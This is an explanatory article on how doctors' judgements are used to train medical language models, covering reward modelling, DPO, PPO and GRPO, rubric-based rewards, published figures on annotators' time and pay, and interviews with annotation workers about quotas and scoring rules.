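# Human annotation for training medical language models: who labels, what it costs and how fast it can go

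## What do doctors contribute to the training of a medical language model?

A medical language model is a computer program that answers health questions, drafts clinical notes or suggests diagnoses in ordinary prose. Developers train one in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it fluent language and a good deal of medical knowledge but doesn't make it answer patients consistently well. In the second, developers train it further on what people regard as good answers. These judgments come from annotators, who label data for training or testing a model and may be doctors, trainees, other experts or lay people.

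Doctors write answers for the model to imitate and judge answers that the model has written. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023) describes a Chinese model that learned partly by imitating doctors, from about 70,000 single questions they had answered and 26,000 longer consultations. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a stomach ache. ChatGPT asked no questions and suggested general remedies (rest, a warm compress, an antacid) and seeing a doctor if the pain went on. The doctor asked where the pain was, how bad it was and how long it had lasted, learned that the patient had vomited and had eaten crayfish the night before, and suggested acute gastroenteritis. But the doctor also mistakenly blamed snail noodles, which the patient had never mentioned. A model that imitates such transcripts learns to ask useful questions, but it also picks up the doctors'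 mistakes and clipped style. Doctors' judgements of the model's answers let a developer reward the useful questions without rewarding the mistakes or the style.

### One question, from draft to reward

Many later projects follow the method OpenAI described for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these. The later training steps all relied on people's judgements of the model's answers.

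Suppose the model drafts four answers from only the patient's first message about the stomach ache. Draft A contains questions about where the pain is, when it began and whether there is fever or vomiting. Draft B lists common causes and home remedies. Draft C is an immediate diagnosis of gastroenteritis. Draft D repeats B's advice and adds that pain settling in the lower right of the belly is nothing to worry about. An annotator ranks A first, and ranks D last because pain that moves to the lower right can mean appendicitis.

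The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of such judgements. The reward model is a separate network, usually built from a copy of the language model, that takes a question and an answer and predicts the score a person would give.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model under training, called the policy, writes new answers, called rollouts. The reward model scores each rollout, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough can produce answers that the reward model overrates. No annotator takes part in this step. OpenAI's team used 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning. The annotator's knowledge of appendicitis therefore affects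 the answers later patients receive only through the patterns that the reward model learned from the rankings.

### What each kind of judgement tells the model

The simplest judgement is a score. InstructGPT's annotators rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. A score is quick to record and gives some indication of how good an answer is, but annotators use scales differently, so one doctor's 5 may be another's 3. In *ProMedical*, a project of the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider this inconsistency the main weakness of scoring in medicine.

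Asking annotators to choose between two answers avoids the problem, since they don't have to agree on what a 5 means. Each choice produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same question with a label marking the better one. But if an annotator prefers A to B and A to D, the two labels are identical, even if B is merely unhelpful and D could lead someone with appendicitis to stay in bed instead of getting care. Geng and colleagues object to plain pairs because the label records neither how much better the preferred answer is nor why.

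Ranking several answers at once produces more pairs for comparison from a single reading. OpenAI showed its annotators between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives thirty-six, but these pairs are far from independent. When the team shuffled them together as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so the team processed all the pairs from one question together.

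A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria for one question, each of which can be checked separately. For the stomach ache, the criteria might be that the answer includes a question about where the pain is, names the signs that call for urgent care and avoids false reassurance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and compute the reward as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the three criteria here weigh 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, an answer that meets only the first two earns 2.0 out of 2.7, or 0.74. The doctor's work goes into the list, which can then be used to score any number of new answers to that question. Whole datasets are now built from such lists.

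The most detailed feedback a doctor can give is a written correction, such as "ask about fever before you suggest a painkiller". Reinforcement learning needs a number, so developers have to use written comments in another way. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model receives its own first answer with the comment and writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developers train the model on it. The method works only if the model can act on comments. In a simple test that involved removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest models then available succeeded in a little over a third of cases, and the smaller ones in less than a tenth.

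Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these signals. They trained the same small model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. A language model scored the answers during training.

| What the model trained on | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
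| A plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A score from 1 to 10, given beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test consists of rubrics, so it favours models trained on rubrics, which partly explains the lead of the last two rows. The rise from 23.9% to 31.7% is harder to explain this way, because neither of those methods used a rubric. The score rose when the grader had a good answer to compare with.

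### Turning preferences into numbers

A reward model has to turn "A is better than B" into a number for A and a number for B. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in this form, where r(A) is the reward of answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards. With no gap, the chance is 50%. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. If it exceeds B's by 3, the chance is 95%.

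Training compares these predictions with the labels. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log P(the answer that the annotator chose)

so the reward model pays little for a choice it expected and a lot for one it did not. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training shifts the rewards to bring the average loss down.

Under this formula, the gap in reward between two answers depends on how consistently annotators prefer one of them. If 73 of every 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 1, whatever the medical stakes. A trivial improvement in wording that everybody likes therefore produces a large gap, while a dangerous omission that a quarter of annotators overlook produces a modest one. The clinical seriousness of an error affects the reward only to the extent that annotators notice the error and vote accordingly.

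### Offline and online training

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy can play that part itself, in a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They define an answer's reward by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the original model was:

reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the original model)

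Here β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the policy to the original model. With this expression in the Bradley–Terry loss, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training is offline, meaning that annotators finish judging a fixed set of answers before it starts and the policy generates no new ones during it. But those answers came from an earlier model, so if the policy starts making a new kind of mistake partway through training, the set may not contain any examples of it.

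Online training scores new answers from the model as it changes during training. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the model and compares each answer's reward with the expected reward. A separate network, typically about as large as the model being trained, estimates the expected reward, so PPO needs a lot of memory and compute.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need the extra network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm uses their average score as the expectation. Suppose four new answers about the stomach ache score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.0, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm makes the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 more likely, the first much more strongly, makes the answer at 0.0 less likely and makes no adjustment for the one at 0.5. It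 also divides each difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group, which makes results from easy and hard questions more comparable.

GRPO judges each answer only against the others in its group, so developers often use many more answers per question than with other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. If every answer in a group earns the same score, the policy learns nothing from that question, however good or bad the answers were.

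Each of those answers needs a score during training. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the reward model providing the scores may become inadequate as the policy changes, and describes retraining it on the policy's newer answers mixed with a tenth of the older data. Some developers combine the two approaches. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, was trained first with a variant of DPO on stored preference pairs and then with PPO on live scores.

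### Why medicine is harder to mark than mathematics

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score a model's answers by comparing them with a known solution or running the code against tests. It can do this a million times for very little money. The same is possible in parts of medicine. Baichuan's developers used fixed rules to score questions with a verifiable answer, such as a diagnosis recorded in a textbook or case history, and a reward model for the rest.

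That remainder includes most of what patients ask. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain why there is no easy way to check answers to such questions: two good answers may have almost no sentences in common, a correct answer may leave out something important, and otherwise useful advice may contain a single unsafe claim. Draft D, which is mostly B's sound advice, has this last problem.

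Marking criteria only as met or not met doesn't separate omissions from errors, because an answer that never mentions appendicitis and an answer that gets appendicitis wrong both receive a "no". Zhu and colleagues therefore had a language model grade each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). With this change, their model's score on the hard questions in HealthBench rose from 32.7 to 36.4, though the comparison used only one training run per grading method. Averaging still lets correct points offset errors, so an answer with two correct points and one wrong one scores the same as an answer with one correct point and two omissions.

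ProMedical treats any safety violation as a veto. Its reward subtracts a penalty for each violation, and a single penalty is at least as large as the highest score the rest of the answer could earn. Geng and colleagues illustrate the rule with a couple who had lost an earlier pregnancy to a severe malformation, had just received a reassuring prenatal blood test and could not reach their doctor. Both candidate answers read the test correctly. One explained that the blood test could not detect the earlier malformation and that a scan at 18 to 20 weeks would be the important check. The other was warmer, but it triggered the veto by claiming more than 15 years' experience of reviewing such reports. Geng and colleagues suspect that annotators simply choosing between the two might well have preferred the second answer, because people tend to favour a confident, authoritative tone.

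*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) observes that many clinical decisions emerge from a sequence of questions, interpretations and actions, and that checking only the last step can reward a procedure that would fail when the case changes. For example, the doctor concluded that the patient had gastroenteritis after asking questions, while Draft C's identical answer was a guess, yet both would be marked right against an answer key.

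### The first medical models trained on human rankings

Two models from mid-2023 applied the InstructGPT recipe to medicine with few changes. For *ClinicalGPT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications drew questions from a Chinese medical forum, annotated 10,000 of them to train a reward model and kept another 4,000 for PPO. People ranked the answers to each question, and each ranking supplied one preference pair for the Bradley–Terry loss. The paper calls them "human labelers" but doesn't give their qualifications, so it is unclear whether any were physicians.

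It is less clear who scored IvyGPT's answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *IvyGPT* that the answers were "scored by human" for informativeness, coherence, human preference and agreement with real doctors' diagnoses, but their next sentence gives the same job to "the scoring LLM", a language model. The passage is almost identical to a paragraph in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, which appeared two months earlier and in which a model such as ChatGPT did all the scoring. The IvyGPT team may have replaced the model with people and missed a sentence when editing, but the paper does not describe any annotators. Its only comparison of IvyGPT with and without reinforcement learning measures the length of the answers, which grew. Neither model is good evidence for what doctors' judgements add, since the papers don't show whether doctors made them.

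OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 sample responses for accuracy, clarity, missing context and misplaced confidence. The company turns their comments into rubrics and evaluation criteria that its researchers use to measure new models. It does not disclose how much of that material is also used as a reward in training.

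## How long does an expert judgement take, and what does it cost?

Published figures for annotating one medical item range from about a minute to an hour of doctors' time, and from about four US cents to about $70 in pay. The lowest come from Bangladesh, where Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *BANTMEDQA*, paid ten general practitioners 20 taka for each answer they wrote to questions patients had posted on Facebook, and 5 taka for each verdict on a colleague's answer. The highest come from Japan, where Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, had doctors adapt 80 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese medicines, guidelines and emergency numbers. One doctor revised each case and two others reviewed it.

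Three other projects fall between these. For ProMedical's test set, Geng and colleagues had physicians compare pairs of answers and check both against a rubric. For the training set in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 111 physicians chose between answers and corrected criteria drafted by a language model. For *MedPAIR* (2025), Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues timed medical trainees as they answered exam questions about patients and then marked how relevant each sentence of the case was.

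| Project and task | Annotators | Minutes per item | Pay per hour | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues: approve or reject a short answer | General practitioners | About 1 | 300 taka ($2.50) | 5 taka ($0.04) |
| Ahmed and colleagues: write a short answer | General practitioners | 2–3 | 400–600 taka ($3.30–$5.00) | 20 taka ($0.17) |
| Hao and colleagues: answer an exam question and mark every sentence | Trainees | 3.28 | – | – |
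| Lyu and colleagues: choose between two answers and correct a rubric | Attending and chief physicians | 5.4 | $24 | $2.16 |
| Geng and colleagues: compare two answers and check both against a rubric | Physicians with at least five years' practice | About 30 | $8 | $4 |
| Hisada and colleagues: adapt a case and its rubric, with two reviews | Mostly board-certified specialists | 60 (planned) | 10,750 yen ($72) | 10,750 yen ($72) |

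Some of these figures come from division, such as ProMedical's $8 an hour, which is based on $4 for half an hour. The conversions assume 120 taka and 150 yen to the dollar. Four of the five datasets are tests, and ClinAlign's is for training. Tests stay small and may be used on many later models, so their makers have more reason to spend half an hour on a case.

### Why the figures are so far apart

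Reading accounts for much of the difference in time. The patients' questions in Bangladesh average 33 words and the doctors' answers 32, and a rater only had to decide whether an answer was correct and complete enough to use. The cases in MedPAIR average 21 sentences, and the trainees marked each sentence as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. ProMedical's physicians read a question and two full answers by leading language models before using the rubric. The weights of the rubric's core criteria add up to 1 and are mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so a typical rubric probably has twenty or more of these criteria. Checking two answers against twenty criteria takes forty decisions, so a physician who spends half an hour on them has 45 seconds for each.

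Pay depends heavily on the country. Ahmed and colleagues compare their rates with the pay of a newly recruited government doctor in Bangladesh, about 346 taka an hour with allowances. Their doctors earned 16% to 73% more than that for writing answers and 13% less for rating them. This was an ordinary wage locally, but it never exceeded $5 an hour. The doctors in Japan earned about twenty times as much.

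Geng and colleagues call their $4 competitive and well above the market rate for annotating text. But most text annotators aren't physicians, and a physician would compare the offer with medical pay. The ProMedical panel included specialists in traditional Chinese medicine, so it probably worked in China. One person interviewed in Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors who train AI models can't keep going", 2026) had a master's degree in neurosurgery and earned about 5,000 yuan a month in community clinics and 13,000 in a full-time job scoring an AI system's answers. On a 40-hour week, at seven yuan to the dollar, those salaries come to roughly $4 and $11 an hour, so ProMedical's $8 lies between them.

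The same hours could therefore cost far more elsewhere. At $200 an hour, ClinAlign's examples would cost about $18 each and ProMedical's pairs $100.

Within one country, more experienced doctors do cost more. According to Yicai, Chinese job advertisements for medical AI work offer between 10,000 and 50,000 yuan a month, and the better-paid posts require more years of clinical practice and a higher professional rank. A project can avoid some of that expense by keeping its questions simple enough for general practitioners. Ahmed and colleagues dropped any question that a general practitioner could not answer with full confidence. By contrast, seven of the eight doctors who worked for Hisada and colleagues were board-certified specialists, in fields such as cardiology and neurology.

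A flat fee per judgement lets a project know its bill in advance, but the doctor bears the cost of hard cases, and the most careful doctors earn the least per hour. A doctor in Bangladesh was paid 20 taka per answer, which came to 600 taka an hour if each answer took two minutes and 400 if it took three. ProMedical pays a flat $4 per pair, so a physician who finishes in 15 minutes earns $16 an hour, while one who spends an hour on a difficult pair earns $4.

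A piece rate can also stay the same however much there is to read. Ahmed and colleagues later asked physicians to rate language models' answers on a five-point scale, again for 5 taka each. The models had instructions to be concise, but their answers could run to 512 tokens (very roughly 380 words), about twelve times the length of a typical doctor's answer. With an hourly rate, annotators don't lose money by reading to the end, but the project pays for slow work, which gives managers a reason to set targets.

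### What 5.4 minutes covers in ClinAlign

Lyu and colleagues report that 7,034 examples took 632.2 person-hours and cost $15,172.80, at $24 an hour. This works out to 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example. The average physician worked for just under six hours and earned about $137.

Several doctors worked on every example. Three of them independently chose the better of two answers. After a language model had drafted the rubric, a doctor suggested corrections and another checked the result, and if they disagreed the rubric went round again. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed one round and none needed more than three, for an average of 1.34. If the 632.2 hours cover all this work, the time for each act is:

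3 preference labels + (2 × 1.34) rubric reviews = 5.68 acts per example

5.39 minutes / 5.68 acts = 0.95 minutes, or 57 seconds per act

The hours may not cover both the labels and the reviews. Lyu and colleagues describe both, then give the total as the time that "these activities" required, and their appendix has no breakdown. Each label took 1.8 minutes if the hours cover only the preference labels, and each review took 2.0 minutes if they cover only the rubric work.

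Even two minutes is a short time for a doctor to choose between two answers, because the doctor has to read the question and both answers. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person reads about 230 words in 57 seconds and 480 in two minutes. The drafting model had instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria, so a doctor who reviewed the list in 57 seconds would have three to eight seconds for each criterion, including the time to read the question. ProMedical's physicians spent about thirty times as long on one pair, but they had to apply every criterion to both answers, which is more work than correcting a list.

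Some of the speed may be harmless. A doctor who labels a pair and then reviews its rubric needs to read the material only once, and a good draft doesn't take long to approve. The physicians may also have recorded less time than they spent. Their corrections did have some effect. A small model trained on the corrected rubrics scored 51.0% on HealthBench, compared with 46.9% for the same model trained on the uncorrected drafts.

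The danger to patients comes from errors that a quick reading misses. A doctor who skims Draft D in the stomach-ache example may miss its one dangerous sentence, and may even prefer the draft because it is longer and looks more thorough. A missing warning is even harder to catch, because the doctor has to think of it unprompted. Similarly, a reviewer given a neat list of twelve plausible criteria has little reason to wonder whether one is missing. If two of the three doctors overlook the same fault, the majority label is wrong, and training then makes that kind of faulty answer more likely.

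How often this happened in ClinAlign is unknown. Lyu and colleagues could have estimated it by having a second group of doctors review a few hundred of the same examples without time pressure, but they report no such check.

### Planned time, measured time and discarded work

MedPAIR measured an average of 3.28 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3.41 minutes. Because times can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means the times were very uneven, probably with many quick answers and a few extremely slow ones. ProMedical and BanTMedQA give rounded averages without the spread. ClinAlign's figure comes from total paid hours, so it doesn't show how much the time differed between easy and hard examples.

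In Japan, each case was allotted an hour, with 30 minutes for the doctor who revised it and 15 for each of the two reviewers. A typical case has 13 criteria. In 15 minutes, a reviewer had to read the conversation, check the wording and weight of every criterion, and judge whether a model's answer met each one. That allows at most about 70 seconds per criterion. The first doctor's 30 minutes were realistic only because a language model had already prepared a Japanese draft with sources, and the specialists wrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

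If the doctors took longer than planned, they earned less than 10,750 yen an hour. But one of the eight was a co-author of the paper, and if that doctor worked unpaid, the seven outside contractors earned more. Even on the planned figures, the Japanese project allowed 4.7 minutes of doctors' time per criterion, compared with 16 to 46 seconds for ClinAlign, which spread 5.4 minutes over 7 to 20 criteria. ClinAlign's time may also include the preference labels.

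The time spent on an item also understates the time needed to produce a usable one. Hao and colleagues kept a trainee's marks only when the trainee had answered the exam question correctly, and 2,918 of the 6,224 submissions met this condition. Wrong answers took about as long as right ones, at 3.30 and 3.26 minutes. All the submissions together took about 340 hours, or 7 minutes for each usable set of marks and nearly 16 minutes for each of the 1,300 questions in the finished dataset.

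BanTMedQA lost much less. Two colleagues rated each of its 2,000 answers, and the team discarded the 196 that either of them rejected. Each answer cost 20 taka and its two ratings cost another 10 in total, so the whole set cost 60,000 taka, about what a new government doctor earns in a month. Discarding the rejected answers raised the cost of each of the remaining 1,804 from 30 taka to 33. The increase was small because most answers were short and uncontroversial. Where doctors disagree more often, a project would lose more of its work or have to pay somebody to settle the disputes.

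### Costs outside the hourly rate

ProMedical shows how quickly a price per item adds up. At least two physicians assessed every pair in the test set without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third, more senior physician settled disagreements. If the first two physicians each received $4 per pair, the 795 pairs took 795 hours and cost $6,360 before adjudication. ClinAlign's doctors spent less time than that on nearly nine times as many examples.

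Geng and colleagues report also paying experts to audit the rubrics in the much larger training set, in batches of 500, but they don't give the amount. If an expert needed ten minutes to check one rubric, a batch would take 83 hours.

Adjudication is easy to leave out of cost estimates when existing staff do it. In the Japanese study, the researchers, some of them physicians, resolved every criticism from the reviewers and every disagreement over the grading of answers. The 60 minutes per case excludes this time. Before the paid work started, they had also run trial cases and written guidelines covering 14 kinds of revision.

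Recruitment and training cost more per judgement when each doctor works only briefly. ClinAlign's 111 physicians worked an average of 5.7 hours each, so one additional paid hour per person to read the instructions and try a few examples would have raised the bill by 18%. A smaller panel working for longer would avoid most of this extra cost but rely on fewer doctors' opinions.

Some research teams pay a company to find annotators. Hao's team recruited its trainees through Centaur Labs, a platform that supplies medical annotators. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same platform to collect 7,356 annotations from ten physicians, seven of them from the United States. Each annotation contained three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a resource such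 as a blood test, a scan or a referral. A platform finds doctors and checks their qualifications for the research team, but it has to cover its own costs, so the client pays more for a judgement than the doctor receives.

### Quotas, rework and the rule against full marks

In August 2026, the health-care publisher 健闻咨询 (Jianwen Consulting) posted interviews with three former annotation workers on the contributor channel of Yicai, a business outlet. The workers speak from memory and under pseudonyms, and the article has no reply from their employers. The interviews therefore can't show how common the practices they describe are, but they do show in some detail how pay rules can change what annotators record.

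Zhong Sheng spent three years at a medical software company in Hangzhou. He had a vocational degree in clinical medicine but had not yet passed the licensing exam for doctors. He extracted diagnoses, drugs, operations and outcomes from patient records as labels for a system that suggested treatments, but he didn't score the system's answers. A new patient's record needed 10 to 20 labels and took two or three minutes. The longest histories needed more than 60 labels and could take over 20 minutes.

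At first the daily quota was 150 patients. Zhong had a base salary of 10,000 yuan a month plus performance pay, and earned a little over 20,000 in total by working until about ten at night. Colleagues who worked through the night could make 40,000 or more. Then competition between developers increased, and the company cut its costs by raising the quota to 180, 200, 230 and then 280. By the time he left, 300 patients a day was not enough for full performance pay, and his income had fallen by more than half. If his output doubled over the same period, he was earning less than a quarter as much per record as before.

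At two to three minutes each, 150 new patients take 5 to 7.5 hours and 300 take 10 to 15, assuming no breaks and no long histories. Zhong recalls running to the toilet. A 20-minute record also counts the same towards a patient quota as a two-minute one, so labellers have most to gain by rushing through the patients who have been ill longest. Zhong doesn't say that he or his colleagues did this, and nobody in the article measured the error rate. He says the system's suggestions hardly improved in three years and never went beyond the standard guidelines, though there could be many reasons for that.

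Zhou Yan, the interviewee with the neurosurgery degree, spent two months scoring conversations between users and a large internet company's AI health assistant. An adequate answer scored zero, with better answers above that and worse ones below. If a user sent a photograph of a serious wound, an answer that only told them to go to hospital at once scored zero. A positive score also required first-aid instructions and some reassurance. Two people scored every conversation and agreed on a result, which a team leader then checked.

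Reviewers also had an unwritten rule not to give full marks too freely. If a reviewer gave too many, the leader sent the batch back for rework. Reviewers therefore looked for faults in answers they considered very good, so that the assistant seemed to keep improving without ever being quite good enough. Zhou saw that the reviewers' jobs depended on this, because they would not be needed once the product had nothing left to correct.

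Zhou nevertheless reports visible improvements every few weeks, which suggests that many of the criticisms were real. The reviewers' written comments went to the engineers and product staff for the next version. Zhou doesn't say whether the scores were used as rewards in training. If they were, a reward model would have learned the invented faults along with the real ones, and the difference between a good answer and an excellent one would have shrunk.

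Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience at a leading hospital in Zhejiang, took part-time work in May 2025 for an hourly fee. The task was to name the likely disease from a photograph alone. The doctors had no agreed format, so their answers varied in detail and in whether they used the latest international classification or everyday names. They then had to reconcile those answers, and the company did not pay for that time. Lin often worked two or three hours for one hour's pay, and left after two weeks.

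Three months later the company, under a new manager, invited Lin back for a training session meant to give everyone the same approach to diagnosis. The work went faster, but the manager told the doctors not to suggest diseases with a very low incidence. Lin thought a doctor who had only a photograph should list every reasonable possibility, including some rare ones. Lin suspected that the company wanted to avoid the arguments and rework that followed when only one doctor named a rare disease, and turned the job down. A dataset made under that instruction would contain few rare skin diseases, even if its dermatologists could recognise them.

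## Why can doctors not score every answer during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes, and even a small training run produces more than a hundred thousand of them. Zhu and colleagues trained ConRub-Med, a model with four billion parameters, on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 questions, and the algorithm used the 256 scores to update it. Three passes through the 5,166 questions took 483 steps:

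483 steps × 32 questions × 8 answers = 123,648 answers

Each pass left out 14 questions, because 5,166 isn't a multiple of 32. The rubrics average 11.49 criteria, so scoring all the answers took about 1.42 million verdicts on single criteria.

Other medical runs are of a similar size or larger. Geng and colleagues used 10,000 questions for GRPO, again with eight answers each, which makes 80,000 answers per pass. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google, 2026) trained a model on whole consultations with simulated patients. The model held several consultations for each of about 57,000 cases, and each consultation ran up to 60 turns. An automatic grader rated the conversation and the paperwork on 26 scales and checked for dangerous mistakes. The paper doesn't give the number of consultations per case, but if it was eight, one pass would produce about 460,000 consultations and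 12 million ratings.

### What human scores would cost

At five minutes per answer, roughly the time ClinAlign's doctors spent on each example, doctors would have needed 10,304 hours to score every answer in ConRub-Med's training run. That is more than five years of full-time work for one doctor. It would have cost about $250,000 at ClinAlign's rate of $24 an hour, or $2.1 million at $200 an hour.

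| Minutes per answer | Doctors' hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,061 | $49,000 | $412,000 |
| 5 | 10,304 | $247,000 | $2.1 million |
| 30 | 61,824 | $1.5 million | $12.4 million |

One minute is realistic for the two-sentence answers in the Bangladeshi dataset, but ConRub-Med's answers are far longer. In the last tenth of the run, they averaged 4,481 tokens, or very roughly 3,300 words. A person reading 240 words a minute needs 14 minutes to read one, before checking any criteria. Reading all the answers in this last tenth would take about 2,900 hours, more than a quarter of the time the five-minute assumption allows for the entire run. Five minutes per answer is therefore optimistic, and careful scoring would probably fall between the second and third rows.

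The table also assumes one run and one doctor per answer. Having a second doctor score each answer would double every figure. Researchers also usually train a model more than once. Zhu and colleagues trained seven versions of the small model for their main comparisons, to find out which parts of the method helped. At five minutes an answer and $24 an hour, human scores for all seven would have cost about $1.7 million.

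### The wait at every step

A rich developer could pay these bills, but money is less effective at reducing the delay. In online training, the algorithm can't update the policy until it has the scores, and the next answers have to come from the updated policy. At five minutes an answer, the 256 scores for one step take 21 hours and 20 minutes of doctors' time, or 64 minutes with twenty doctors working at once. At that rate, 483 steps take 515 hours, which is about three weeks with shifts around the clock or nearly 13 weeks at 40 hours a week.

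If scoring an answer took one minute, the same twenty doctors would delay each step by 13 minutes and the whole run by 103 hours. If it took thirty minutes, each step would take more than six hours and the run would take 386 eight-hour days.

Hiring more doctors helps only up to a point. With 256 doctors each scoring one answer, every step would still take five minutes and the run 40 hours. All 256 would have to be available at once, and each step would last until the slowest had finished. The trainees in MedPAIR varied so much in speed that the slowest of 256 people could easily take several times as long as the average. The doctors would also have to wait, presumably on full pay, while the policy generated its next set of answers.

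Eight GPUs would sit idle for a combined 4,120 hours while twenty doctors scored the answers. Geng and colleagues' entire GRPO run took about 450 GPU-hours, though on an older type of chip.

Developers can reduce the idle time by continuing to train the policy for a while before the scores arrive. The scores then apply to answers from an older version of the policy, and the longer the doctors take, the more the policy has changed.

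### Human and machine throughput

A doctor who takes five minutes to score an answer on 11.49 criteria has a throughput of about 138 judgements an hour. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on one GPU, made about 7,300 an hour when Hisada and colleagues used it to grade answers in their Japanese test. The table applies both rates to ConRub-Med's run.

| Who scores the answers | Verdicts per hour | Time per training step | Time for the whole run |
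|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 138 | 21 hours | 10,304 hours |
| Twenty doctors | 2,760 | 64 minutes | 515 hours |
| One GPU | 7,300 | 24 minutes | 195 hours |

One GPU therefore grades about as fast as 53 doctors. The advantage is smaller for long answers, for which Hisada and colleagues report about 4,000 verdicts an hour, but their grader reread the whole conversation for each criterion. ConRub-Med's grader checks an answer against all its criteria in one call, so it needs about 124,000 calls instead of 1.4 million. GPUs can also run overnight, and a developer can add more without recruiting or training anybody.

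The gap in price is wider. One of the commercial graders that Hisada and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash on a low reasoning setting, cost $0.00084 per verdict. This was the half-price rate for batched requests, which can take too long to return results for use in training. At the full rate, 1.42 million verdicts would cost about $2,400, around a hundredth of the cost of doctors at $24 an hour.

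Automatic scoring still takes a good share of a project's resources. Zhu and colleagues used four of their eight GPUs for the grader, and they trained each version of the model only once, partly because of the expense of grading eight answers per question. Fast, inexpensive scores are also useful only if most of them are correct.

### Why doctors can't finish the labels beforehand

Doctors cannot remove the delay by scoring all the answers before training starts, because each score applies only to one particular answer. The policy generates words partly at random, so it will almost never produce the same long answer twice, and training also changes the kind of answer it tends to produce.

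In the stomach-ache example, the annotator preferred Draft A, which asked about the pain, to Draft D, which gave false reassurance. Suppose the policy quickly learns to stop writing answers like D. The label comparing A with D is then of little further use. The policy now writes many versions of A, some with four questions and some with fifteen, and no doctor has said whether fifteen is too many. The original labels record only that the draft with questions won, so a reward model trained on them may well give the version with fifteen a higher score.

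Something similar happened in ResidencyRL, where Liévin and colleagues found that, without a limit on length, their model asked about as many symptoms as it could instead of asking the questions that would separate the likely diagnoses. They added a penalty that starts at 30 turns and grows until 40. Even with the penalty, consultations grew from between about 13 and 24 turns at the start of training to between 16 and 32 by step 100. Doctors who had labelled only the early consultations would have seen hardly any of the longer ones.

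Labels collected at the start of training also reveal little about good habits the model hasn't yet learned. Before training, the model rarely asked patients about their work or lifestyle, and it scored 1.31 out of 5 for this on ordinary cases, compared with 2.64 after training. Doctors labelling the early consultations would have had few such questions to praise or correct.

Rubrics last longer than scores because they are written for a question rather than a particular answer, so a grader can apply them to answers that nobody foresaw. They can still become less useful as the policy improves. In ConRub-Med's first pass, all eight answers received the same score in 144 of 5,152 groups, and in the third pass this happened in 398. Most of these ties were at full marks. A tied group gives GRPO no training signal, so the rubric was no longer useful for training on those questions, even if a doctor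 could still have told the answers apart.

### Stored answers against fresh ones

Geng and colleagues compared offline and online training, using the same scoring rules for each method. They measured overall accuracy on their own test of 795 questions.

| Method | Answers used in training | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored pairs written by other models | 72.05 |
| PPO | Fresh answers from the policy | 74.20 |
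| GRPO | Fresh answers from the policy, in groups of eight | 76.39 |

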